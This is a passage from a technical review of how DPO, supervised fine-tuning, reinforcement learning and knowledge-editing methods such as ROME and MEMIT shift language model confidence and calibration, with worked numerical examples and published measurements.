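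Xie and colleagues draw the same distinction between predicting preferences and predicting outputs. They conclude that DPO has to make the model overconfident in preferred replies. The loss alone doesn't imply this, since the preferred reply can also lose probability, as in the example where it fell from 0.30 to 0.06.

### Where the lost probability goes

When training pushes down one token's probability, the softmax determines how the other tokens share the probability it loses. A gradient step of size s that lowers log p for token y changes the logit of y by −s(1 − p_y) and the logit of every other token j by +s·p_j, so the other tokens that were already likely get the largest logit increases.

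Suppose a model is choosing between four city names, and take s = 1.

| | Paris | Lyon | Nice | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down "Rome" | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down "Paris" | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |

Pushing down "Rome" lowers its probability by only 0.008, but the probability of "Paris" rises by 0.10, nearly all of it taken from "Lyon" and "Nice". "Paris" would gain just as much if it were the wrong answer.

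*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a "squeezing effect" that occurs when training pushes down the probability of a token. Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple softmax classifier that this token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains. If the distribution is sharply peaked, every token except that top one loses probability.

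They then trained small language models with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs. The preferred replies, the rejected replies and rephrasings of both became less probable during training. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred reply and added up those tokens' log-probabilities. In one run the total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The effect was stronger when they had fine-tuned the model for longer before DPO, because fine-tuning had made the rejected replies less likely and the distribution more peaked.

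This account leaves out the upward push on the preferred reply, which can matter a lot. Suppose both replies are single tokens after the same prompt. Pushing up the preferred token changes each logit j by −s·p_j and adds a further s to the preferred token's own logit. Pushing down the rejected token changes each logit j by +s·p_j and subtracts a further s from the rejected token's own logit. The p_j terms cancel, so the preferred logit rises, the rejected one falls and the rest stay the same, which means the preferred token must gain probability. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation and argue that squeezing dominates when the text before the two tokens differs, as it does once two longer replies have diverged. Squeezing alone is therefore a weak explanation for changes in a one-letter multiple-choice answer.

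Yet even a preferred response of a single token can lose most of its probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, each with one preferred and one rejected token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained probability. They call such a drop in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement.

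Their explanation is that a network can't adjust each logit separately. A token's logit is the product of that token's vector and a hidden vector that summarises the text so far. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −0.5) for "Yes". The step is then (0, −1), which leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. The more similar the two replies are, the more their vectors cancel out, and the less the step raises the preferred one's logit.

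Displacement isn't always harmful. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the tokens whose probability rose notably were other spellings such as "yes". A researcher who measured only the original token would conclude that the model's confidence had collapsed, although its answer meant the same thing. In another experiment, the meaning did change, and training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

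*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as one phenomenon. The cancellation for single tokens suggests that it can arise in at least two ways, through the softmax and through the shared vectors.

Neither route makes a loss of calibration inevitable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that take images as well as text, attributes squeezing to rejected replies that already have low probability, rather than to an inherent flaw in preference training. DPO gives each update less weight as the model separates the preferred reply from the rejected one. With β = 0.1, however, that weight falls to a fifth of its initial value only after the odds favoring the preferred reply have grown 3.5 billion-fold. Long replies can reach that figure because their probabilities multiply over many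 tokens. In a one-token answer, the weight hardly falls before the rejected token's probability is close to zero.

Ren and Sutherland expect less squeezing when developers draw the rejected replies from the model itself, since a model seldom generates replies to which it assigns very low probability. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also trains on the model's own attempts. When it pushes down a confident wrong answer, confidence falls, as it does when "Paris" is pushed down in the table. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, where the strength of the push varies from token to token and the model generates new training replies at every iteration.

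### How supervised fine-tuning can miscalibrate

Xie and colleagues, like Nakkiran and colleagues, expect supervised fine-tuning to give well-calibrated confidence when the training data are representative of the task. Calibration also depends heavily on the model not memorising its examples.

The first risk comes from training repeatedly on a small set of examples. Take ten questions that look alike, six with the answer A and four with the answer B. If a model can't distinguish them, its loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of 0.6. After enough passes, the model can learn to distinguish the questions by incidental details, such as names. The training loss is then lowest when the model gives every example's answer a probability of 1. On a new question of the same type, it may answer A or B with 0.95 confidence, depending on which example the question resembles. If such answers are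 right 60% of the time, the average loss on new questions is 1.23, compared with 0.67 for a calibrated model with the same accuracy. A developer who uses only accuracy to decide when to stop training won't detect this overconfidence.

Ren and Sutherland tracked a similar process in language models. The probability of the example replies rose throughout supervised fine-tuning. The probability of rephrasings of those replies rose at first and then fell, so probability became more concentrated on particular wordings. Replies that belonged to other questions in the training set also became more probable, which means a model can grow more confident in an answer because it was the right answer to a different question.

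Fine-tuning on examples that always sound sure can raise a model's raw confidence in an answer without teaching it anything about that answer. Suppose a model gives 0.30 of its probability to replies such as "I'm not sure", 0.42 to A and 0.28 to B. Fine-tuning on examples that always state an answer removes the first group. If nothing else changes, A rises by 0.18 to 0.60 and B rises to 0.40. The confidence in A normalised over A and B was already 0.60, so its calibration is unchanged, but the replies no longer express any doubt.

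Fine-tuning on facts that the model didn't know is a more serious problem. If a person's birthday doesn't appear in the pretraining text, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of about 1/365. The model has no way to infer the date, so it can fit a fine-tuning example that gives the birthday as 7 March only by memorising it. The same weight changes may also make the model more likely to state a definite date for other unfamiliar names. Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning on new information could at first reduce the rate of falsehoods but later increased it.

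Finally, a model can be calibrated on its tuning data and miscalibrated in use. Suppose 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the tuning set have the answer "yes". The model learns to assign "yes" a probability of 0.8 when it has no other evidence, which is correct for that set. If only half of the users' questions have the answer "yes", the model still assigns it a probability of 0.8 but is right 50% of the time. This can happen even when the loss is proper and the training succeeds, because the proportion of "yes" answers has changed.

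### Grading that rewards guessing

The way people grade answers also affects confidence, because developers train and select models to do well on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing scores higher than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

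Suppose a developer uses this grade as the reward in reinforcement learning, and a model is evenly split between saying "I don't know" and making a guess that has a 10% chance of being right. The expected rewards are 0 for "I don't know" and 0.1 for the guess. With β = 0.1, the KL formula multiplies the odds of guessing by e, so the probability of a guess rises from 0.50 to 0.73. For a guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, the probability rises only to 0.507. The reward always favors guessing, but under a KL penalty the effect is weak when the guess is very unlikely to be right.

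Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t and that wrong answers should cost t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and for t = 0.75 it is 3 (their text gives 2, which doesn't fit their formula). With a penalty of 3, the guess with a 10% chance has an average score of −2.6, so the model does better to abstain.

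This rule favors abstaining at the right times, but it doesn't calibrate the probabilities of the model's answers. Suppose t = 0.75 and the model has an answer that is right 80% of the time. Answering scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and abstaining scores 0. The expected reward rises linearly with the probability of giving the answer, so it is highest when that probability is 1. If the model answers, its chance of being right should be above 75%, but the token probabilities needn't show whether that chance is 80% or 99%.

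### Whether reinforcement learning must cause overconfidence

Xie and colleagues write that the sharpening in reinforcement learning is "fundamentally at odds" with calibrated confidence. This is close to what the mathematics shows for unrestricted training with a right-or-wrong reward, but it is too strong a claim about all reinforcement learning.

Sharpening can improve calibration when a model starts out underconfident. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 0.60, but that answer is right 90% of the time and the only alternative is right the other 10%. With β = 0.5, the formula raises the model's confidence to 0.88, which is much closer to its accuracy. A small enough β would make the model overconfident.

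*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that strong KL penalties also limit the change, and that stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen level often has much the same effect. In the worked case with β = 0.1, the divergence between the new and old probabilities is 0.26. Stopping at about 0.02 would leave the model's confidence near 0.70 instead of 0.917. But such limits usually apply to an average over many prompts. An average of 0.026 still allows confidence to rise from 0.60 to 0.917 on one question in ten if it doesn't change on the others.

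Real training can also depart from the formula. If rewards are random, every answer has the same expected reward, so the formula predicts no change. Clay and colleagues argue that random rewards lower a model's entropy when the training prompts are narrow. The model samples its likely answers most often, so those answers receive most of the rewards. They find that random rewards raise entropy and make the model less capable when the set of prompts is broad.

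The most direct counterexample is a different reward. Suppose the model writes a confidence c next to its answer and earns 1 − (c − a)², where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the average reward is

$$1 - 0.6(1-c)^2 - 0.4c^2$$

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and its reward is 1 minus the squared difference between its stated confidence c and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Its expected reward is 0.76 at c = 0.6, 0.67 at c = 0.9 and 0.60 at c = 1, so it does best by writing "60%". Li and colleagues list several recent methods that reward stated confidence with a proper score, and one that applies such a score directly to the distribution over answers.

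If only the statement is rewarded, the reward is still highest when the model always writes the same answer followed by "60%", so the probabilities of all these tokens move towards 1. The written percentage can then be accurate while the token probabilities for the same answer suggest near-certainty.

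## Theory: how a knowledge edit shifts probability

Suppose someone edits a model so that it completes the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with the edit target "Paris". The model's confidence in "Paris" then depends on the editing method. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) is the easiest method to analyse because its weight change has an exact formula.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

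Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that keep a vector for each token and add to it at every layer. Part of each addition comes from attention, which copies information from earlier tokens. The rest comes from a small feed-forward network that works on one token at a time. Its last step multiplies a vector k by a matrix W. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats this step as a memory, in which k is a key that identifies the subject and the product Wk is a value that carries what the model has stored about it.

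"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested which layers matter for recalling facts by running GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 facts that it knew. Adding noise to the vectors for the subject's name cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one internal vector to its original state while keeping the noise recovered more than a third of that loss when the vector was in a middle layer, at the last token of the name. The feed-forward networks contributed much more to this effect than attention did. ROME, the paper's editing method, therefore edits the matrix W in layer 18 of GPT-2 XL.

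The edit needs a key k\* for the subject. To compute it, ROME runs the model on the subject's name after several short random prefixes and averages the vector k at the name's last token. A token's vectors depend only on the text up to that token, so the words after the name do not affect its key.

Next comes the value. ROME leaves the weights alone at this stage and searches for a vector v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the layer's output at the name. Gradient descent minimises

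$$L(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log p_v(\text{target} \mid x_j, \text{prompt}) + \lambda\, D(p_v\,\|\,p_0)$$

Here x_j is a random prefix, p_v is the model with v in place, p₀ is the unedited model and λ is a fixed weight. The KL divergence D compares the predictions of p_v and p₀ after the words "Space Needle is a", so that the edited model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. The search produces a vector v\*.

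ROME then changes W so that the key k\* produces the value v\*:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{T}}{k^{*T}C^{-1}k^*}$$

Multiplying both sides by k\* confirms that Ŵk\* = v\*. The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix.

The matrix C limits how much the edit changes the rest of the memory. It is the sum of kkᵀ over many ordinary keys, and ROME estimates it, up to a constant factor, from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Of all the matrices that send k\* to v\*, this Ŵ has the smallest total squared effect on the outputs for those ordinary keys. The inverse of C gives little weight to directions in which ordinary keys are large. For example, suppose keys have only two entries, C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and k\* is (1, 1). The output for an unrelated key (1, 0) then changes by 10% of the change for k\*. If ROME used k\* in place of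 C⁻¹k\*, it would change by 50%.

### The confidence at which the optimiser stops

The search for v\* runs for at most 20 steps and stops sooner if L(v) falls to 0.05. The divergence term is never negative, so at a loss of 0.05, −log p averages 0.05 or less. For a one-token target, the geometric mean of the probability over the prefixes is then at least e^(−0.05), or 0.951. Common implementations of ROME average the loss over the target's tokens, so the search can stop when this mean is 0.861 for a three-token target.

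These numbers are minimums, and the last step can go well above them. In 7,500 test edits of GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that the new answer's probability exceeded the old answer's by 97.9 percentage points on average, so the new answer's probability must have averaged at least 97.9%.

L(v) does not depend on how well the evidence supports the new fact. If the search succeeds, the target's probability ends up above the same floor whether the edit is a correct update from a reliable source or a typing error. Suppose someone makes 100 edits, of which 60 are true, and the model ends up giving each target a probability of 0.95. Scored against the edit targets, the model is 100% accurate and underconfident by 0.05, but scored against the facts, it is 60% accurate and overconfident by 0.35.

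Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that edited models tend to be underconfident because of where the edit stops. An edit succeeds once the target is clearly more likely than its rivals, so the method does not need to raise the probability further. They say a mathematical explanation is still missing. At the edited prompt, ROME's floor keeps the gap between confidence and accuracy small, at least for short targets. The gap can be larger when the same question is worded differently.

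### Paraphrases and overlap with the edited key

Let k be the key at the subject's name in some other prompt. Putting k into ROME's formula gives

$$\hat W k = Wk + \omega(k)\,(v^* - Wk^*), \qquad \omega(k) = \frac{k^{*T}C^{-1}k}{k^{*T}C^{-1}k^*}$$

The other key receives the same change in value as the edited key, multiplied by its overlap ω. The overlap is 1 for k\* itself and 0 for a key that the edit does not affect. It can also be negative. Paraphrases often have an overlap below 1 because different words come before the name. In Hasegawa and colleagues' example, the edited prompt is "The name of the country of citizenship of Leonardo DiCaprio is", while the paraphrase starts with his name.

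For a question with two possible answers, we define the margin as the logit of the new answer minus the logit of the old one. In this example, the margin is −4 before the edit, so the new answer has a probability of 0.018. The edit adds 7 at the edited prompt, raising the margin to 3 and the probability to 0.953. We assume that every paraphrase also starts at −4 and that its margin moves in proportion to its overlap.

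| Overlap | Margin after the edit | Probability of the new answer | Top answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (edited prompt) | 3.0 | 0.953 | new | 0.953 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.909 | new | 0.909 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.711 | new | 0.711 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.634 | new | 0.634 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.550 | new | 0.550 |
| 0.3 | −1.9 | 0.130 | old | 0.870 |
| 0.1 | −3.3 | 0.036 | old | 0.964 |

On the four paraphrases with overlaps from 0.6 to 0.9, the model gives the new answer every time, so its accuracy is 100%. Its mean confidence is 0.70, so it is underconfident by 0.30. The top answer changes as soon as the margin passes zero, at an overlap of 0.571, but the new answer's probability is then only just above one half.

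The last two rows have the opposite effect. The edit barely reaches these paraphrases, so the model still gives high confidence to the old answer, which now counts as wrong. Over all six paraphrases, accuracy is 0.67 and mean confidence is 0.77, so the model is overconfident by 0.11. An edit can therefore make the model underconfident or overconfident, depending on how many paraphrases it reaches.

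The edit harms the ranking of answers by confidence even more. Among the six paraphrases, a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one in only one of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.125. The paraphrases that the edit misses keep the confidence of the old fact, while those it only just reaches end up near 0.5.

How firmly the model held the old fact also matters. If the margin is m₀ before the edit and m₁ at the edited prompt afterwards, a paraphrase with overlap ω ends at

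$$(1-\omega)\,m_0 + \omega\,m_1$$

With m₁ = 3 and an overlap of 0.7, the new answer's probability is 0.86 for a starting margin of −1, 0.71 for −4 and 0.43 for −8. In the last case, the old answer is still more likely. At the edited prompt, all three edits give the new answer the same probability, because the optimiser makes a larger change when the model was more confident in the old answer.

Running the optimiser for longer would raise confidence on the paraphrases. If it stopped when the margin at the edited prompt reached 8 instead of 3, the four paraphrases with the largest overlaps would have a mean confidence of 0.98. But the edit would then add 12 to that margin instead of 7, and its effect on every other key would grow in the same proportion.

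The original tests of ROME fit this account. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 96.4% of paraphrases, but the average gap between their probabilities was only 62.7 percentage points, compared with 97.9 on the edited prompts. Since the two probabilities can't add to more than 100%, the new answer's average probability on paraphrases was between 63% and 81%. The 96.4% isn't an accuracy rate, because a third answer may have been more probable than both.

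### Why an edit reaches other facts

The overlap formula applies equally to a paraphrase and to a question about something else. If an unedited subject's key overlaps with k\*, its value changes too.

Some interference of this kind is unavoidable in a linear memory. ROME assumes that C has an inverse, which means that the ordinary keys span every direction a key can take. The edited key is then a weighted sum of ordinary keys. If Ŵ gave the same output as W for every ordinary key, it would also give the same output for k\*, and there would be no edit. The smallest possible total squared change in the ordinary outputs is

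$$\frac{\lVert v^* - Wk^*\rVert^2}{k^{*T}C^{-1}k^*}$$

and ROME's update achieves it. The denominator is larger when k\* points in a direction that ordinary text seldom uses, so an edit to a subject with an unusual key does less damage. The numerator grows with the size of the change that the new answer needs.

For most facts, the effect of one edit should be tiny. If k\* is no more unusual than the average key, its mean squared overlap with ordinary keys is 1/d, where d is the number of entries in a key. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so a typical overlap is about 0.0125 in size, and a change of 7 logits at the edited prompt becomes a change of about 0.09 elsewhere. But this average includes every kind of token, and similar subjects have more similar keys. To test for unwanted changes, Meng and colleagues chose subjects that shared the old answer, because they expected the edit to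 affect those most.

Suppose the edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris also adds 1.4 to the logit of "Paris" relative to "Seattle" for a less famous Seattle building, whose key has an overlap of 0.2 with the Space Needle's. If the logit of "Seattle" was 4 higher than that of "Paris" before the edit, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.98 to 0.93 and the answer stays right. If it was only 1 higher, "Paris" becomes the top answer with a probability of 0.60. For a building that really is in Paris, with an overlap of 0.1 and a starting lead of 1 for "Paris", the edit raises the probability of the right answer from 0.73 to 0.85, although the model has learned nothing about that building.

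Effects that are negligible for one edit can build up over many. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that accuracy on neighbouring facts kept declining as the same model was edited repeatedly.

### Where the linear calculation breaks down

The matrix W is linear, so the overlap formula is exact for the output of the edited layer. It is only approximate for probabilities because every later layer is nonlinear, so doubling the change in value doesn't necessarily double the change in the margin. The two-answer example also leaves out the possibility of a third answer, which can become the most likely one when the old answer has lost probability and the new one hasn't gained enough.

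The example also puts the whole difference between two prompts into their keys. Consider "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and "The Space Needle opened in the year". The text up to the end of the name is the same, so the keys are identical, and both prompts receive the same change in value. Only the later layers can prevent "Paris" from becoming the answer to the second. A better approximation for the change in a margin is

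$$\Delta m = \omega(k)\,s_q$$

where s_q is the amount by which the full change in value would move the margin for question q. It is 7 for the edited question in the example, and ideally it would be 0 for a question about the opening year. ROME's loss encourages that only through the one prompt "Space Needle is a".

*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) observed that methods for locating knowledge tend to find the parts of a model related to a fact's subject, not to the whole fact. An edit there should spill over mainly to other questions about the same subject. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. After ROME edits, the average probability of the edit target rose from 0.6% to 54% on other questions about the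 edited subject, but only from 0.3% to 2.5% when the edited question was asked about other subjects.

They blame the shared objective of current weight-editing methods, which is to raise the probability of the target after a given prompt. A model can satisfy this objective by associating "Microsoft" with "Steve Jobs", without treating Jobs as the company's founder. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) makes a similar objection, that steering the output towards a target with the smallest possible change encourages shortcuts that don't depend on meaning. The linear formula doesn't distinguish such a shortcut from a change in what the model treats as fact, since either can produce the required value at k\*.

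An edit to a fact may also fail to change its reversed form. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is in Seattle". The two statements have different subjects and therefore different keys. After an edit to the first, the model may be as confident as before in the second, even though the two now contradict each other.

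### How MEMIT, MEND and IKE differ

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to insert thousands together. It searches for a suitable vector for each new fact, much as ROME does, and then changes several layers. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of R are the changes in value they need, the update to a layer is

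$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

Here C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary keys, where the weight λ sets how much the old memories count relative to the new ones. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two methods is that ROME requires the new key to produce exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT treats the new fact as one more squared error to balance against the old ones.

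Because of that balance, the layer makes only a fraction a/(1 + a) of the requested change for a single edit with key k\*, where a = k\*ᵀC₀⁻¹k\*. Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical λ, and GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries, so for an average key, a is about 1.1 and the fraction is about 52%.

MEMIT partly makes up for the shortfall by editing six layers of GPT-J in turn. It aims to make a sixth of the required change at the first layer, a fifth of what remains at the second, and so on, until it aims for all of the remainder at the last. If each layer's edit produces 52% of the change intended for it, and each change carries through to the last layer, the edits produce 79% of the total change. In the two-answer example, the edited prompt would end with a margin of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, instead of 0.953. Subjects with unusual keys would come closer to the full change.

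The search for the target vector can also fall short. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists MEMIT's settings for GPT-J, which allow at most 25 steps and limit the added vector to 0.75 times the original vector's length. A fact that needs a larger change may therefore end up with a lower probability. MEMIT's confidence can be lower than ROME's even at the edited prompt, for reasons again unrelated to evidence.

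MEND, or Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition, starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact would use. For one token at a linear layer with input x, this gradient is a matrix δxᵀ, where δ measures how the loss changes with the layer's output. MEND's auxiliary networks turn x and δ into new vectors x̃ and δ̃, and the weights change by a multiple of δ̃x̃ᵀ. The layer's output for another input x′ then changes in proportion to the overlap x̃ᵀx′. ROME computes its overlap from C, whereas MEND's networks learn which inputs should overlap from earlier training on many example edits.

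The final confidence of a MEND edit depends on what the auxiliary networks learned, because MEND has no search that continues until the target reaches a set probability. Meng, Bau and colleagues tested two versions of MEND on the same kind of edits to GPT-2 XL. With auxiliary networks trained on general text, the new answer was more probable than the old one at 99.1% of edited prompts, but the average gap was only 70.9 percentage points. With networks trained on edits like those in the test, the average gap was 99.2 percentage points.

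IKE, short for in-context knowledge editing, leaves the weights alone and puts a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in Paris" before the question. If the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, Bayes' rule gives the new odds for a given question:

$$\frac{p(A \mid \text{fact})}{p(B \mid \text{fact})} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \times \frac{p(\text{fact} \mid A)}{p(\text{fact} \mid B)}$$

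The inserted sentence would move the margin from −4 to 3 only if it were e⁷, or about 1,100, times as likely in text where the answer is "Paris" as in text where it is "Seattle". No optimiser enforces this ratio, so the old answer can remain more probable than the new one if its initial probability was high enough.

The calibration argument for base models applies better to IKE than to the other methods, because pretraining text contains many questions that follow a statement of the answer. The model's confidence after such a prompt should roughly match how often the answer agrees with the statement in similar text. But most of those statements are true, or at least consistent with the surrounding text, while the statements in editing tests are often deliberately false.

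Removing the inserted sentence restores the original model exactly, so IKE can't damage answers to prompts that don't contain it. While the sentence is there, it can still affect the answers to other questions. When Zhang, Ye and colleagues placed a new fact before an unrelated question, unedited GPT-J gave the edit target an average probability of 4.6%.

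## Measurements on fine-tuned models

A matched experiment is one of the two main ways researchers measure how training affects confidence. They train copies of the same model with different methods and test every copy on the same questions. If the training data are also the same, the method is the most likely cause of any difference in calibration.

The alternative is to compare released pairs, each consisting of a base model and its developer's post-trained version. This takes far less compute and covers many more models, but the two versions differ in several ways. The developer may have applied supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in turn, often on unpublished data. The post-trained version also usually needs its input in a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Comparing a released pair can therefore show that post-training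 as a whole made calibration worse, but rarely which step did so.

### One starting model trained in several ways

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models: the base model Mistral-7B; Zephyr-7B-SFT, which is Mistral-7B after supervised fine-tuning on instructions; and Zephyr-7B-DPO, which is the SFT model after further training with DPO. They estimated each model's confidence in the meaning of an answer from 50 sampled replies. The DPO model was badly calibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated.

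This fits their theory that training with a proper loss favours calibration. It also suggests that the DPO stage is the cause, although it can't separate the effect of the DPO loss from that of the preference data. The evidence comes from a single lineage of small models.

Xie and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a chat model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one copy with SFT, one with GRPO and one with DPO, each for 1,600 steps on examples from the same set of 35,000. Four of their seven tests had a fixed set of labels: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and AG News (sorting articles by topic). For these four, they measured confidence as the normalised probability of the label the model chose.

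The other three tests were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with and without retrieved documents. After the model had answered in its own words, they asked it whether the answer was correct. The confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the total for "Yes" and "No". The averages over the seven tests were:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
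|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the model's confidence much better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On TriviaQA without documents, AUROC, which measures this separation, rose from 0.829 to 0.908, although accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.5%.

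Xie and colleagues summarise the other two results by saying that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but their figures only partly support this. DPO lowered the average AUROC, while GRPO left it almost unchanged, and both methods lowered the ECE on all seven tests.

They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without correcting the confidence. That explanation fits the tests with fixed labels. On BoolQ, the starting model had a mean confidence of 0.994 and an accuracy of 84.4%. GRPO raised accuracy to 87.7%, while confidence, already close to 1, rose only to 0.997.

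On TriviaQA without documents, GRPO lowered the ECE from 0.255 to 0.191 but raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the drop. The published averages for each tenth of the answers, ordered by confidence, show that after GRPO the less confident half had a mean confidence of 0.002, although 24% of those answers were right. The more confident half had a mean confidence of 0.99, but only 85% were right. The underconfidence in one half partly cancelled the overconfidence in the other, so the signed error was only −0.05, compared with +0.18 before training. After DPO, the signed error was almost exactly zero, but the ECE was still 0.172.

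A right-or-wrong reward should produce confidences near 0 and 1. Xie and colleagues applied such a reward to both the answers and the "Yes" or "No" judgement, with a KL penalty of only β = 0.001. At that value, by the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, a difference of 0.01 in expected reward changes the odds 22,000-fold.

#### Ordering among answers with confidence near 1

The results for tenths also show that tiny differences between very high confidences can separate more reliable answers from less reliable ones. In the starting model, nine of the ten groups of BoolQ answers had a mean confidence that rounds to 1.000. Accuracy still rose from 65% in the lowest of those nine groups to 99.7% in the highest.

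GRPO preserved most of this ordering, and accuracy rose from 72% to 99% across the same nine groups. After DPO, accuracy rose from 76% in the lowest group to 92% in the next, then stayed between 93% and 96%. On TriviaQA with documents, the DPO model got 88% of its most confident tenth of answers right, compared with 94% of the fifth tenth. Within the upper range, higher confidence no longer meant that an answer was more likely to be right, so rescaling the confidences couldn't fix the ordering. One possible cause is that many probabilities were so close to 1 that the computer stored them as the same number.

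#### Limits of the comparison

According to Xie and colleagues, Qwen3's confidence was already close to 1 before the experiment because its developers had used GRPO as its last training stage. The GRPO result therefore shows what more reinforcement learning does to an overconfident model, but not what it does to a calibrated base model, which has much more room to become overconfident.

The SFT copy also had an unusually favourable task. Its examples came from the training sets of the same benchmarks, with right answers labelled "Yes" and wrong answers labelled "No". SFT therefore trained the same judgement that the test measured, using a proper loss. The model had little opportunity to memorise the examples, since 1,600 steps at 32 examples per step is about one and a half passes over 35,000 examples. Instruction tuning for a chat model seldom includes labelled examples of the model's own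 mistakes, so it may not improve calibration in the same way.

The DPO data were also unusual. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, the rejected reply was an empty string, so the pairs taught the model to prefer giving an answer to giving none. In ordinary preference training, people choose between two real answers, often partly on style, so a developer using that kind of data could see a larger or smaller effect.

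### Released base models and their post-trained versions

The best-known comparison of a released model with its base version is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which plots the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. Calibration was clearly worse afterwards. Later papers often cite this plot as evidence that RLHF harms calibration. But the plot covers only one model, and OpenAI didn't describe the training in enough detail for others to repeat it, so the plot can't show which part of the training caused the change.

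Nakkiran and colleagues have since run a much broader comparison, with more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, TriviaQA, SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4o) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics). Each prompt contained five worked examples, and they again sampled 50 replies per question, at temperature 1. They asked for short answers, full sentences and, on the mathematics sets, step-by-step reasoning. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of the ECE.

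Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration was similar for short answers and full sentences. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Among base models that answered directly, calibration had no visible relation to accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues note that earlier studies that found better calibration in larger base models used multiple-choice questions and next-token probabilities. The more accurate a model is, the less overconfident it can be. A model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer is overconfident by 0.10 if it is right 90% of the time, and by 0.60 if it is right 40% of the time. A stronger post-trained model can therefore have a lower ECE simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

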